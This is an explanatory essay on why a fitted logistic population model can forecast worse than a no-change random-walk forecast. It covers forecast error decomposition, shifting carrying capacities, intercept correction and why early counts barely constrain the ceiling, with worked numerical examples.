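# Why a logistic population model can forecast worse than a random walk, and what that says about explanatory and predictive models

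## The logistic model, the random-walk forecast and how they are compared

The logistic model is a standard equation for the growth of a population with limited resources. In the model, a small population grows almost exponentially, then slows as crowding sets in, and finally levels off at a ceiling. Biologists apply it widely. *Predicting population extinction in lattice-based birth-death-movement models* (2020) lists tumour cells, spruce budworms and jellyfish polyps among its uses. Since the equation describes growth from the first few individuals to the plateau, it also seems possible to forecast a population by fitting the curve to the counts so far and reading off the later years.

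A logistic model can forecast worse than a rule that uses no biology and predicts that next year's population will equal this year's. This is puzzling because crowding does slow the growth of many populations, and one would expect a model with a roughly correct cause to have at least some advantage. To see how that advantage can vanish, we need to define both forecasts exactly and score them fairly.

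### The logistic equation

The model is a single differential equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the population size and dN/dt is its rate of change. The growth rate r is how fast the population grows per head when it is too small for crowding to matter. K is the carrying capacity, or ceiling, at which growth stops. Dividing both sides by N gives growth per head as r(1 − N/K), so the equation assumes that crowding lowers growth per head in a straight line, from r when N is near zero to zero when N reaches K. Total growth is growth per head times N, so it first rises and then falls as the population grows. It peaks at N = K/2, the inflection point, where the population adds rK/4 individuals per unit of time.

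Starting from N₀ individuals, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + A·e^(−rt)), with A = (K − N₀)/N₀

A logistic population that starts with 10 animals, a ceiling of 1,000 and a growth rate of 0.5 per year reaches about 110 animals after five years. Unchecked exponential growth would have produced 122, so the ceiling has had little effect by then. The inflection point comes a little after year nine, and by year twenty the population is 996.

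Pierre-François Verhulst published the logistic model in 1838, in *Notice sur la loi que la population suit dans son accroissement*. According to the textbook chapter *Feedback in Dynamical Systems*, he later suggested that growth slows because good land is scarce, and he wrote of a natural long-run level of population, though without the modern idea of carrying capacity. The history *Pierre-François Verhulst and the logistic law of population* recounts that Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed rediscovered the curve in 1920, but that demographers no longer rely on this approach to forecast human populations.

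The logistic is an idealised model, meaning that it knowingly leaves out or distorts features of its target in order to isolate a few causes. It leaves out a lot:

- **Age.** N counts a newborn and a breeding adult alike, so a population of juveniles grows exactly as fast as an equally large population of adults.
- **Migration.** Nobody arrives and nobody leaves.
- **A changing environment.** r and K are constants, which gives a drought, a new predator or a new crop no way to enter.
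- **Delays.** Growth responds to crowding at once. In a real population, hunger this year may reduce births next year or later, and the population can overshoot its ceiling in the meantime.
- **Chance.** The same start always leads to the same future, and a population that begins above zero never dies out.

Modellers can add some of this back. *Predicting population extinction in lattice-based birth-death-movement models* compares simulated individuals, which move, breed and die at random, with equations for their average density. An approximation that allows for chance extinction matched the simulations more closely than the standard deterministic equation did. *Incorporating non-linear mechanistic dynamics into spatio-temporal models via the SPDE approach* (2026) combined logistic growth with movement through space. For a simulated, dispersing population, this model forecast better than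 statistical models without the growth mechanism. The plain logistic equation is still the easiest to fit to a short list of yearly counts, and it most clearly raises the puzzle of why a logistic model can forecast worse than a random walk.

### Two forecasts without a mechanism

A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous value plus a random step, with every step independent of the earlier ones. If the steps average zero, the best guess for any future date is the last observation. This is the no-change forecast. For a population last counted in year n, the forecast k years ahead is

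forecast for year n + k = N(n)

The random-walk forecast is a flat line because the forecaster treats a rise and a fall as equally likely. The line looks unrealistic, but using it doesn't require expecting the series to stand still, as Nau (2014) points out in *Notes on the random walk model*.

If the steps have a non-zero average d, the walk has drift, and the forecast becomes N(n) + kd. The obvious estimate of d is the average past change, which equals the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps between them. The values in between cancel out, so the estimate depends heavily on where the record starts. For populations, a constant percentage change usually makes more sense than a constant change in the number of animals. The random walk with drift then applies to the logarithm of N, and the forecast is compound growth from the last count, N(n)(1 + g)^k, where g is the average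 growth per year.

This second rule is closely related to the logistic. Ecologists often use a yearly, noisy version of the logistic called the Ricker model, in which the change in log population is r(1 − N/K) plus a random disturbance. Without the crowding term N/K, the change is a constant plus noise, which makes log population a random walk with drift. *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* (2020) uses this random walk as the null model for testing the Ricker model and the closely related Gompertz model. So a logistic forecast made far below the ceiling is nearly the same as a forecast of constant percentage growth, and one made at the ceiling is the no-change forecast. The forecasts differ mostly in between, where the logistic predicts when growth will slow and how sharply.

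If the series is a random walk whose independent steps have mean zero and standard deviation s, the error of the no-change forecast after k steps is the sum of those steps. Variances of independent quantities add, so the error has variance ks² and standard deviation s√k. The typical error therefore grows with the square root of the horizon and is twice as large four steps ahead as one step ahead. Nau gives the example of the exchange rate between the dollar and the euro. Daily changes had a standard deviation of 0.00775 dollars, so the forecast error twenty business days ahead has a standard deviation of 0.00775 × √20, or about 0.035 dollars.

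If the population has a trend of d per year that the no-change forecast ignores, the trend adds kd to the miss, and the root mean squared error becomes √(ks² + k²d²). With random steps of 10 animals and a trend of 2 animals a year, the error one year ahead is 10.2 instead of 10, so knowing the trend perfectly would reduce the error by about two percent. At 25 years, the same trend raises the error from 50 to about 71. The no-change forecast is thus hard to beat at short horizons even when the population is plainly growing, and the case for a growth model has to rest mostly on longer horizons.

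The no-change forecast can be applied to any series, so using it doesn't imply that populations are random walks. (A literal random walk in animal numbers would eventually go below zero.) Lunsford and West (2023), in *Random Walk Forecasts of Stationary Processes Have Low Bias*, applied it to series that are not random walks. They simulated 1,000 series that keep returning to a fixed average, and compared the no-change forecast with a model of the correct form. The no-change forecast had a higher root mean squared error in every sample, yet its signed errors averaged closer to zero than the model's in most of them. This happens because its one-step errors are the successive changes of the series, which sum to the last value minus the first. A low average error is therefore weak evidence of a good forecast, and comparisons should use the absolute or squared size of the errors.

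Lunsford and West add that if a series returns to its average very slowly, the no-change forecast might still tend to have the smaller squared error, because the rival model's parameters have to be estimated from data. A population that takes decades to recover its usual level would be such a series.

The benchmark also has clear weaknesses. *Prediction in Projection* (2018) notes that carrying the last value forward is reasonable for exchange rates, which have little predictable structure and mostly change by small amounts, but particularly bad for a series that changes a lot at every step. If an insect is abundant every second year and scarce in between, the forecast is wrong every year, and almost any other model would look good beside it. For a series close to a random walk, however, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, argue that one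 cannot judge a more complex method without this comparison. On a true random walk, any apparent improvement on the no-change forecast is luck. Using the last count requires no modelling, so a model that forecasts worse leaves the forecaster worse off than having no model.

### Fitting and forecasting

Fitting the logistic model means choosing r, K and a starting value so that the curve passes close to the observed counts. A close fit is weak evidence that the curve will forecast well, because the same counts were used to choose it. A forecast must be tested out of sample, on data that the forecaster did not use for fitting. The forecast origin is the last date whose data the forecaster may use, and the horizon is the time from the origin to the date being forecast.

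The simplest test splits the record once, say by fitting to the first thirty years and forecasting the next ten. Hewamalage and colleagues object that a single split of one series gives only one forecast per horizon, and the result may depend on what happened in that particular period. The objection is serious for a logistic curve, because forecasting from before the inflection point is a different task from forecasting near the ceiling, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. The remedy is a rolling origin, which means forecasting from year thirty, then from year thirty-one, and so on, and averaging the errors separately for each horizon. In a 2000 review of such tests, Tashman distinguished two ways of using the new data as the origin moves. Updating keeps the old parameters and only feeds in the latest observation, while recalibration estimates the parameters again.

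Information about the future can leak into the test in less obvious ways. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against smoothing or rescaling a whole series before splitting it. The equivalent mistake with a logistic model would be to set K from the plateau in the full record and then "forecast" the approach to it. The teaching page *Simple forecasting models* adds that a forecaster who tries very many models on the held-out years and keeps the best one may just have fitted those years too.

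The result can also depend on where the logistic forecast starts, which is easy to overlook. The fitted curve usually misses the last count by some amount. A forecast read straight off the curve includes that error, while the alternative is to keep the estimates of r and K and restart the equation from the last count. Nau draws the same contrast between a fitted trend line, which stays anchored at the centre of the data, and a random walk with drift, which restarts from each new observation.

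Suppose the fitted model has r = 0.1 per year and K = 1,000. In the latest year, the fitted curve gives a population of 450, but the actual count is 480. A year later, the count is 500.

| Forecast | Value for next year | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 480 | 20 |
| Read off the fitted curve | 475 | 25 |
| Logistic restarted at 480 | 505 | 5 |

The same equation with the same parameters loses to the no-change forecast when its forecasts are read off the curve and beats it when they are restarted from the latest count. Restarting is the better choice when the gap of 30 animals comes from process noise, meaning random changes in the population itself, because those 30 animals exist and will breed. If the gap is observation error, a mistake in counting, both the restarted forecast and the no-change forecast carry the mistake forward. Real counts contain both kinds of error, usually in unknown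 proportions. If the logistic model loses only because its forecasts were read off the curve, the loss is little evidence about whether crowding works as the equation assumes.

### Scaled error

Comparing forecasts across populations requires a common scale, because an average error of 50 animals is large for a herd of 80 but negligible for a colony of a million. Percentage errors, the usual choice, become infinite when a count is zero. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) instead proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is the mean absolute forecast error divided by the mean absolute one-step change in the fitting data.

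For example, a population might have yearly counts of 100, 108, 120, 130 and 136, with the first four used for fitting and the fifth for testing. The changes within the fitting data are 8, 12 and 10, which average 10. The no-change forecast for the fifth year is 130, which is off by 6, so its scaled error is 6/10, or 0.6. If a fitted logistic model forecast 145, it would be off by 9, for a scaled error of 0.9.

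As the example shows, a MASE below 1 does not necessarily mean that a method beat the no-change forecast, though people sometimes read it that way. The divisor is the average one-step change in the fitting years, but the no-change forecast is tested on later years, when growth may have slowed. The score also depends on the horizon. By the square-root rule, a no-change forecast of a pure random walk four steps ahead has a MASE of about 2, meaning that its errors are about twice the average one-step change in the fitting data. The safe procedure is to compute the scaled error of both methods over the same dates and compare them.

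### Where forecast error comes from

A standard result in statistics splits the error of a forecast into parts, and with it the puzzle starts to look less strange. For a forecast of a new observation, the expected squared error is

expected squared error = irreducible noise + bias² + estimation variance

Irreducible noise is the variation that would remain even with the right model and exactly the right parameters. Bias is the gap between the average forecast, over all the data sets one might have collected, and the true expected value. It arises when the model has the wrong form. (Lunsford and West use "bias" to mean the average error in one actual run of forecasts.) Estimation variance measures how much the forecast would vary from one possible data set to another, because each would give somewhat different parameters.

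In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) uses this formula to distinguish explanatory from predictive modeling. An explanatory model is meant to represent the causes of an outcome, so its builder tries above all to keep bias small. Someone who wants accurate predictions of new observations may accept a less faithful model if it reduces the sum of bias and estimation variance. Shmueli shows that a wrong model can therefore sometimes predict better than the correct one.

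Suppose the present population is known exactly and next year's random variation has a standard deviation of 20 animals, which adds 400 to the expected squared error of any forecast. Suppose also that the logistic equation is true and its forecasts are unbiased, but uncertainty about r and K gives them a standard deviation of 40. Their expected squared error is then 400 + 1,600 = 2,000. The no-change forecast has no parameters to estimate, so it has no estimation variance, but if it leaves out an expected growth of 30 animals, it has a bias of 30. Its expected squared error is 400 + 900 = 1,300, which is lower than the logistic model's even though its assumption of no growth is false. Because the noise term is the same for both, the no-change forecast has the lower expected error whenever the growth it leaves out is smaller than the standard deviation that estimation adds to the logistic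 forecast.

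## A constructed population: how the logistic loses although its equation is true

A forecaster who knows that a population grows logistically, knows its growth rate and counts every animal correctly can still do worse than the no-change forecast if the estimate of the population's ceiling is wrong enough. A short calculation shows how large that error has to be.

### The logistic equation in reciprocals

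The calculation replaces N with its reciprocal, u = 1/N. As the population grows, u falls, and it levels off at 1/K. Since du/dt = −(1/N²)·dN/dt, putting in the logistic equation gives

du/dt = −r(u − 1/K)

In this form the equation is linear. The gap between u and 1/K closes at the constant rate r, in the same way that a hot drink cools towards room temperature. After h years a fraction f = e^(−rh) of the gap remains:

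u after h years = 1/K + f(u_now − 1/K)

With r = 0.14 per year, f is about one half after five years and one quarter after ten.

Now suppose the forecaster knows r but has only an estimate of the ceiling, K̂. Restarted from the latest count, the logistic forecast of u is 1/K̂ + f(u_now − 1/K̂). Subtracting it from the true value cancels everything that involves u_now:

error of the logistic forecast = (1 − f)(1/K − 1/K̂)

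The no-change forecast of u is u_now, or 1/N_now, so

error of the no-change forecast = (1 − f)(1/K − 1/N_now)

The two errors differ only in that the first has K̂ where the second has N_now. The no-change forecast is therefore a logistic forecast that uses the present population as its estimate of the ceiling. Both errors include the factor 1 − f, so the better forecast is the one whose ceiling estimate is nearer to K on the reciprocal scale, and on that scale neither the growth rate nor the horizon affects which forecast is better.

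For a population still below its ceiling, an estimate between N_now and K always beats no change. An estimate below N_now always loses, because it predicts a decline while the population grows. An overestimate wins until 1/K̂ lies as far below 1/K as 1/N_now lies above it, which happens when

1/K̂ = 2/K − 1/N_now

If the population is below K/2, the right-hand side is negative, so no ceiling satisfies the equation. This means that before the inflection point, even a forecaster who expects unlimited exponential growth beats the no-change forecast. After the inflection point, a forecaster who overestimates the ceiling by too much loses to the no-change forecast.

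### How wrong the ceiling can be

In this example, the true ceiling is 1,000, the present population is 800 and f = 0.5 at the forecast horizon. The reciprocal u therefore moves halfway from 1/800 (0.00125) to 1/1,000 (0.001), reaching 0.001125, and the population becomes 889.

| Forecast | Predicted population | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 800 | 89 |
| Logistic, K̂ = 1,200 | 960 | 71 |
| Logistic, K̂ = 1,500 | 1,043 | 155 |

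The logistic still forecasts better than the no-change forecast when its estimate of the ceiling, K, is 20 percent too high. At 50 percent too high, its error is much larger than the no-change forecast's, and early counts often leave K uncertain by more than 50 percent.

The limit in this example is K̂ = 1,333 on the reciprocal scale but only about 1,257 when we count errors in animals. An estimate of 1,300 falls between the two and gives a forecast of 990. This forecast is 102 animals too high, which is worse than forecasting no change, but it is the better forecast when we measure errors in reciprocals. Similarly, the economists Clements and Hendry (2010) warn in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* that, beyond one step ahead, mean squared errors may rank two models in opposite orders for the level of a series and for its changes. A herd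 manager presumably cares about errors in animals, so the stricter limit is the relevant one here.

In animals the horizon matters too. Far enough ahead, the logistic forecast reaches K̂ and the population reaches K, so the logistic wins only if K̂ is less than K − N_now too high. That puts the limit at 2K − N_now, or 1,200 in the example. How much error the logistic can afford depends mostly on how near the population already is to its ceiling:

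| Population now (K = 1,000) | Largest K̂ that beats no change, f = 0.5 | Largest K̂ that beats no change, very long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | no limit | 1,700 |
| 500 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| 800 | 1,257 | 1,200 |
| 950 | 1,053 | 1,050 |

Overestimating the carrying capacity can remove the advantage a growth model usually has at long horizons. With 800 animals and K̂ = 1,250, the logistic's error at f = 0.5 is slightly smaller than the random walk's (87 animals against 89), but its long-run error is larger (250 against 200).

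Errors in the growth rate, r, do less damage. If the forecaster knows K and underestimates r, the forecast lies between the present population and the true future one, so it is always more accurate than a forecast of no change. An overestimate can be less accurate, but in the example r would have to be about three and a half times too high.

The comparison so far leaves out chance. Suppose that the population has reached its ceiling and that a random disturbance pushes u up or down at every step. Neither forecast can predict the next disturbance, so it adds the same amount to both expected squared errors. The rest of each forecast's error is again 1 − f times the distance between its implied ceiling and the true one. For the no-change forecast, the root mean square of that distance is the standard deviation of the population's fluctuations around K. The logistic therefore has the larger expected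 squared error whenever K̂ is wrong by more than this standard deviation. With f = 0.5 per year and yearly disturbances of about 20 animals, a population with a ceiling of 1,000 fluctuates with a standard deviation of 20/√(1 − 0.25), or about 23 animals. An error of 2.5 percent in K̂, or 25 animals, is then enough to make the logistic forecast worse than the no-change forecast.

### When the ceiling moves

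A forecaster may have estimated K correctly from decades of counts and still have the wrong value after a drought or after a new competitor arrives. Suppose a population is at its ceiling of 1,000 when the ceiling drops to 600, and let f = 0.5 per step. The logistic and the random walk both restart from each new count, but the logistic keeps the old ceiling.

| Step | Population | No-change error | Logistic forecast | Logistic error |
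|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 250 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 2 | 667 | 83 | 857 | 190 |
| 3 | 632 | 35 | 800 | 168 |
| 4 | 615 | 16 | 774 | 159 |

Neither forecast allows for the drop, so both miss the first step by 250 animals. After that, the no-change error shrinks quickly because each new count already includes part of the decline. The logistic predicts a recovery at every step while the population continues to fall. Even after the population has settled at 600, the model keeps forecasting 750 for the next step. The logistic's error, measured as the difference between the reciprocals of the actual and forecast counts, is the same at every step, (1 − f)(1/600 − 1/1,000).

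If the ceiling had risen from 600 to 1,000 instead, the logistic model's error would have grown from 150 animals at the first step to 233 at the fourth, while the no-change forecast's error would have fallen from 150 to 37.

Economists know this failure well. Many of their forecasting models are equilibrium-correction models, in which a variable moves a fraction of the way back to its long-run mean each period. The logistic is such a model for the reciprocal of the population, with 1/K as the mean and 1 − f as the fraction. Clements and Hendry call a change in the mean a location shift. They show that if a model keeps the old mean after a shift, every later one-step forecast has the same average error, equal in size to the fraction times the shift. This is the constant error of the logistic above.

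Clements and Hendry also divide the possible sources of forecast error into seven categories, including omitted variables, badly measured data and imprecise estimates. Many of these mainly make forecasts more variable. Location shifts, which Clements and Hendry regard as the main cause of systematic forecast failure, produce long runs of errors in the same direction. So a logistic model that leaves out age structure may forecast tolerably for years, but a model with the correct equation and an outdated ceiling will not forecast well.

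The naive rule that they compare with these models predicts that the next change will equal the last one. They use it because most economic series have a trend. For a series without one, differencing once is enough and gives the no-change forecast. They attribute the rule's success to the latest observation, which comes from the real process and so reflects all its shifts and all the influences unknown to the forecaster. But the rule does not predict shifts. In their words, it "closely tracks outcomes after the event", and if the shift comes after the forecast, it does no better than the equilibrium model, as in the first row of the table.

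*Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems* (Hendry, 2005) shows how large these errors can be, using rough figures from a model of British money holdings. The variable closes a tenth of its gap each period, ordinary random errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 percent, and the equilibrium shifts by 50 percent. The model's forecast one period ahead is then off by 5 percent on average, more than three times the ordinary error. Its long-range forecasts are off by the full 50 percent. One period after the shift, the naive rule has an average error of only 0.5 percent. Hendry remarks that after such a shift the model's forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction to the data, just as the logistic forecasts a recovery during a decline.

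Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, made a similar error in forecasting productivity. It kept predicting a return to the pre-2008 growth trend long after that trend had ended, according to the Economics Observatory, a website that explains economic research. Plotted together, the successive forecasts stick out from the actual series like the spines of a hedgehog. The growth rate had shifted rather than the level, but the forecasts likewise returned to a state that no longer existed.

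### Repairing the forecast

A reader could fairly object that nobody would keep a ceiling of 1,000 after four misses in the same direction. The forecaster could re-estimate the model or use its recent errors to correct its forecasts. Both repairs can work, but each has drawbacks.

Re-estimating the model with all the data, old and new, weakens its estimated pull towards equilibrium. *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2008) follows a model of British money holdings through the Banking Act of 1984, which legalised interest on current accounts and so made people want to hold more money. Before the Act, holdings were estimated to close about 10 percent of their gap from equilibrium each quarter. With data up to 1989, the estimate was 5 percent and drifting towards zero. A model with one fixed equilibrium can fit data that stay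 away from it only if the pull is weaker. If the pull reaches zero, the model describes only changes and has no equilibrium, which for a logistic population means no ceiling. Fitting the model only to counts made after the drop avoids this, but leaves few counts to estimate from.

The second repair, known as intercept correction, adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. Applied to the logistic in reciprocals, it gives

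forecast of next u = u_now + f(u_now − u_previous)

The old ceiling has cancelled out. In the corrected forecast, the next change in u is a fraction f of the latest one. When the population has fallen from 1,000 to 750, this gives 667, which is exactly right, as are the forecasts for the next two steps. The no-change forecast misses the same three steps by 83, 35 and 16. The corrected logistic is more accurate because it still uses the true speed at which the population adjusts.

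That perfect score depends on the absence of noise. Suppose again that a random disturbance with variance σ² hits u at every step. The latest error of the model now contains the latest disturbance as well as the effect of the shift, and the correction carries both forward. These are the error variances one step ahead for a population that fluctuates around an unchanged ceiling, with f = 0.5:

| Forecast | Error variance |
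|---|---|
| Logistic with the correct ceiling | σ² |
| No change | 1.33σ² |
| Logistic corrected by its latest error | 2σ² |

Correcting a model that needed no correction thus doubles its error variance and makes it worse than the no-change forecast. Two steps ahead, the corrected model's error variance is 2.8 times that of the uncorrected model. If the ceiling has moved, the correction improves the forecast once the constant error from the outdated ceiling exceeds σ. With disturbances of 20 animals around a ceiling of 1,000, the ceiling would have to fall below about 962 for the correction to help.

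After the population has settled at the new ceiling, however, the corrected logistic still has a variance of 2σ², compared with 1.33σ² for the no-change forecast. It beats no change only during the transition, while the population is still moving fast. Averaging several errors reduces the variance, provided they all date from after the shift. Averaging four lowers it to 1.25σ², slightly better than no change, but four steps must pass first.

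Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, derived this trade-off between bias and variance and tested it on British wages, prices and unemployment. They estimated an equilibrium model on data through 1979, just before a decade of recession and new economic policy, and forecast up to early 1993. They compared it with a model of changes only, which had no equilibrium to return to. The equilibrium model described the earlier data better. The table gives root mean squared errors in approximate percent for hourly earnings, calculated from their reported average errors and standard deviations.

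| Forecast of earnings | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 12 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of changes only | 1.3 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| Equilibrium model | 1.7 | 5.2 | 9.6 |
| Corrected by latest error | 1.2 | 4.5 | 12.6 |
| Corrected by average of four errors | 1.1 | 3.2 | 9.0 |

One quarter ahead, the correction makes the forecast slightly more accurate than that of the model without an equilibrium, when it had been less accurate. Three years ahead, correcting by the latest error makes the forecast worse, because the standard deviation rises from 3.7 to 12.2 even though the average error falls from 8.9 to 3.2 percent. Correcting by the average of four errors works better, but the model without an equilibrium is still more accurate at that horizon. The data cover one country in one turbulent period, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern, which agrees with the algebra.

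A forecaster who knows when the shift happened can write it into the model, but the result depends on what shifted. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, distinguish a direct change in the mean from one that follows from a change in the speed of adjustment. A similar distinction applies to the logistic. Its equation for u, the reciprocal of the population, is du/dt = r/K − ru, where r/K is the amount by which each additional animal lowers growth per head. If poorer food cuts r by 40 percent and leaves r/K unchanged, the ceiling falls from 1,000 to 600 and the population also adjusts more slowly. A forecaster who learns the new ceiling but keeps the old r predicts a fall to 750 at the first step, but the population falls only to 815.

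That is still far better than the no-change forecast, which misses by 185, but real cases can turn out worse. Castle and colleagues fitted a model of British wage inflation to data from 1862 to 2009 and forecast the next nine years. Ignoring past shifts gave a root mean squared error of 1.89 percent. Adding the shifts as changes in the mean improved the fit but raised the forecast error to 3.36 percent. Treating some of them as changes in dynamics lowered the error to 2.59 percent, which was still worse than ignoring the shifts. In their model of unemployment, the same treatment reduced the error from 0.67 to 0.40 percent.

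Corrections based on past errors can also stop being useful when conditions change, since they rely on future errors resembling past ones. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) simulated processes whose persistence dropped abruptly halfway through. Over the whole sample, the corrections reduced the mean squared error by about a quarter. After the drop, they raised it by 11 or 21 percent, depending on the type of correction.

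## Why early data say little about where growth will stop

A ceiling estimated from early counts will often be too inaccurate for a useful logistic forecast. This is because growth per head in the model is r(1 − N/K), and while the population N is small compared with the ceiling K, the factor 1 − N/K is close to one whatever K is. At 20 animals, it is 0.98 for a ceiling of 1,000 and 0.99 for a ceiling of 2,000. To tell these ceilings apart, a forecaster has to detect a difference of about one percent in growth per head, but good and bad years may change it by far more than that.

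Not knowing the growth rate r makes the ceiling even harder to estimate, because a slightly lower growth rate combined with a much higher ceiling can produce similar early data. The table compares a population that starts with 10 animals and has a ceiling of 1,000 with two alternatives that also start with 10.

| Year | K = 1,000, r = 0.50 | K = 2,000, r = 0.49 | No ceiling, r = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
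| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 27 | 26 | 26 |
| 3 | 43 | 43 | 42 |
| 4 | 69 | 69 | 68 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 10 | 600 | 806 | 1,215 |
| 20 | 996 | 1,978 | about 148,000 |

During the first five years, the three columns never differ by more than one animal, so no realistic survey could tell them apart. The counts determine r to within a few percent, but they are consistent with a ceiling of 1,000, a ceiling of 2,000 or no ceiling.

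Suppose the first column shows the true population and a forecaster in year five uses the second to predict it. The logistic forecast for year ten is 206 animals too high, much closer than the no-change forecast of 110, which is 490 too low. For year twenty, however, the logistic forecast is 982 too high, while the no-change forecast is only 886 too low.

The solution of the logistic equation also shows when the counts begin to depend on K. If the starting number is fixed, raising r by one percent raises the population at time t by about rt(1 − N/K) percent. Raising K by one percent raises it by about (N/K)(1 − e^(−rt)) percent. For the population in the first column, this gives:

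| Year | Population | Effect of 1% higher r | Effect of 1% higher K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 476 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 13 | 870 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 996 | 0.04% | 1.0% |

The inflection point comes just after year nine. Well before then, a large error in K barely changes the curve, so the error is hard to detect from the counts. By year thirteen the two parameters matter about equally, and at the plateau the counts depend almost entirely on K.

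*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) reports that Daly and colleagues found the same switch in sensitivity in a sigmoid (S-shaped) growth model in 2018. They used a version of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the probability of the data depends on each parameter. Early data were sensitive to the growth rate and largely insensitive to the ceiling, and this reversed as the population passed the inflection point.

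### Curves that are identical until half the ceiling

So far the forecaster has at least known that the growth is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues drop that assumption and write S-shaped growth in the general form

dy/dt = k·H(y)·y

Here y is the growing quantity, k is its initial growth rate (corresponding to r), and L is the ceiling (corresponding to K). The damping function H equals 1 when y is near zero and falls to 0 when y reaches L. Total growth is proportional to H(y)·y, so the inflection point comes where that product is largest. In the logistic model, H is the straight line 1 − y/L, but it may have a different shape for other populations. The ceiling is where H reaches zero, and early data only contain information about H near its starting value.

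The difficulty becomes absolute in one of their examples, the family of curves with

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

Until y reaches L/2, the smaller of the two terms is 1, so growth is exactly exponential. Beyond L/2, growth per head falls, reaching zero at L. If two populations have ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000 but the same starting size and the same k, they stay exactly equal until they reach 500. The first then begins to level off, while the second keeps growing exponentially until it reaches 5,000. Total growth peaks at L/2, the inflection point, so growth per head doesn't decline at all before that peak.

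A parameter is identifiable if the available data can in principle determine it. The logistic ceiling K is identifiable even early on, because three error-free counts determine the three unknowns: r, K and the starting value. But it is only weakly identifiable, because an error of one animal can hide a doubling of K. In the min(1, 2 − 2y/L) family, the ceiling L is not identifiable from counts below L/2, even if there are infinitely many of them and they contain no errors.

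Waiting for the inflection point solves only part of the problem. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice the population at the inflection point, but this rule depends on the shape of H, as four curves plotted by Sandberg and colleagues show. All four follow the logistic line for H until y = 0.5, where they have their inflection point. After that, H falls with a slope of −1, −1.5, −2 or −3. The first slope continues the logistic line and leads to a ceiling of 1. The others lead to ceilings of 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67, although the data up to the inflection point are the same.

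Damping can change in this way when later growth involves different individuals from early growth. The first buyers of a new technology are often enthusiasts, and their behaviour may be a poor guide to how many other people will ever buy it. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated an infection in a population with one small group and one large one. Two different sets of assumptions about immunity and incubation periods produced the same case numbers for 18 days, and then the curves diverged strongly. Any method that used only those 18 days would have to make the same forecast for both. An ecologist could face the same problem with a species that fills its best habitat first.

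Software can still fit a logistic curve to such data and report a ceiling with a margin of error. The margin is calculated as if H were certain to be a straight line, so it leaves out what may be the largest source of error. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

### An experiment with five noisy points

Sandberg and colleagues also tested how well one can estimate the ceiling when the curve really is logistic. They used a curve with a growth rate of 1, a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point at time 0. They sampled it at times −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1 and added a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each point.

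They then estimated the parameters by Bayesian updating, which starts with a prior distribution over possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. The priors were uniform, from 0 to 4 for the growth rate, from 0 to 2 for the ceiling and from −4 to 4 for the time of the inflection point. They repeated the procedure 500 times with new random errors. The ceiling estimates averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they fixed the growth rate at its true value, the average was 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.19. They conclude that knowing the growth rate improves the estimate of the ceiling.

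The five points contain little information. The true curve's heights at those times are about 0.007, 0.018, 0.047, 0.119 and 0.269, so a typical error is at least as large as each of the first three. With data this weak, a Bayesian estimate stays close to the centre of its prior. The prior for the ceiling runs from 0 to 2, so its centre is 1, which is the true value. A forecaster who ignored the data and reported 1 would have been exactly right all 500 times.

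The average of 1.04 is therefore weak evidence that the method can estimate an unknown ceiling. A stricter test would set the true ceiling at 0.5 or 1.7, keep the same prior and check whether the estimates move toward the new value. The prior also rules out any ceiling above 2, which prevents the very large overestimates that early data would otherwise allow.

Knowing the growth rate may not have made the typical estimate more accurate. If the standard deviations describe the spread over the 500 runs, the root mean squared error is √(0.12² + 0.14²), or 0.18, with the growth rate unknown and √(0.04² + 0.19²), or 0.19, with it known. Knowing it reduced the bias but increased the spread. The estimate of 0.88 is more informative because the data moved it below the true value, where the prior was centred.

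### Why fitted curves level off too soon

In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) draws on 15,000 to 20,000 of his own fits to warn that any fitting program is generally biased towards a low ceiling. The fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the constraints of the fit allow, and noisier data make the bias worse.

Sandberg and colleagues observe that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the present level, which for a logistic curve puts the inflection point at the present. When they fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates, the estimated inflection point moved forward with the forecast date until the epidemic reached the real one.

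A small calculation shows one way this can happen. If growth per head has fallen by a fraction q since the population was very small, the logistic model implies a ceiling of N/q, where N is the current population. In the example with r = 0.5 and K = 1,000, growth per head at 110 animals is 0.445, so q is 0.11 and the implied ceiling is correct. If a bad year lowers growth per head by 0.1, to 0.345, q becomes 0.31 and the implied ceiling is only 355. If a good year raises it by 0.1, to 0.545, growth per head is above r and no ceiling fits. A forecaster who discards such results as failed fits, or whose software forbids them, is left mostly with ceilings that are too low.

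Forecasts of peak oil show a similar pattern. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues describe how later forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production continued to rise. Not all of these predictions came from fitted sigmoids, so the fitting bias can explain only some of the errors.

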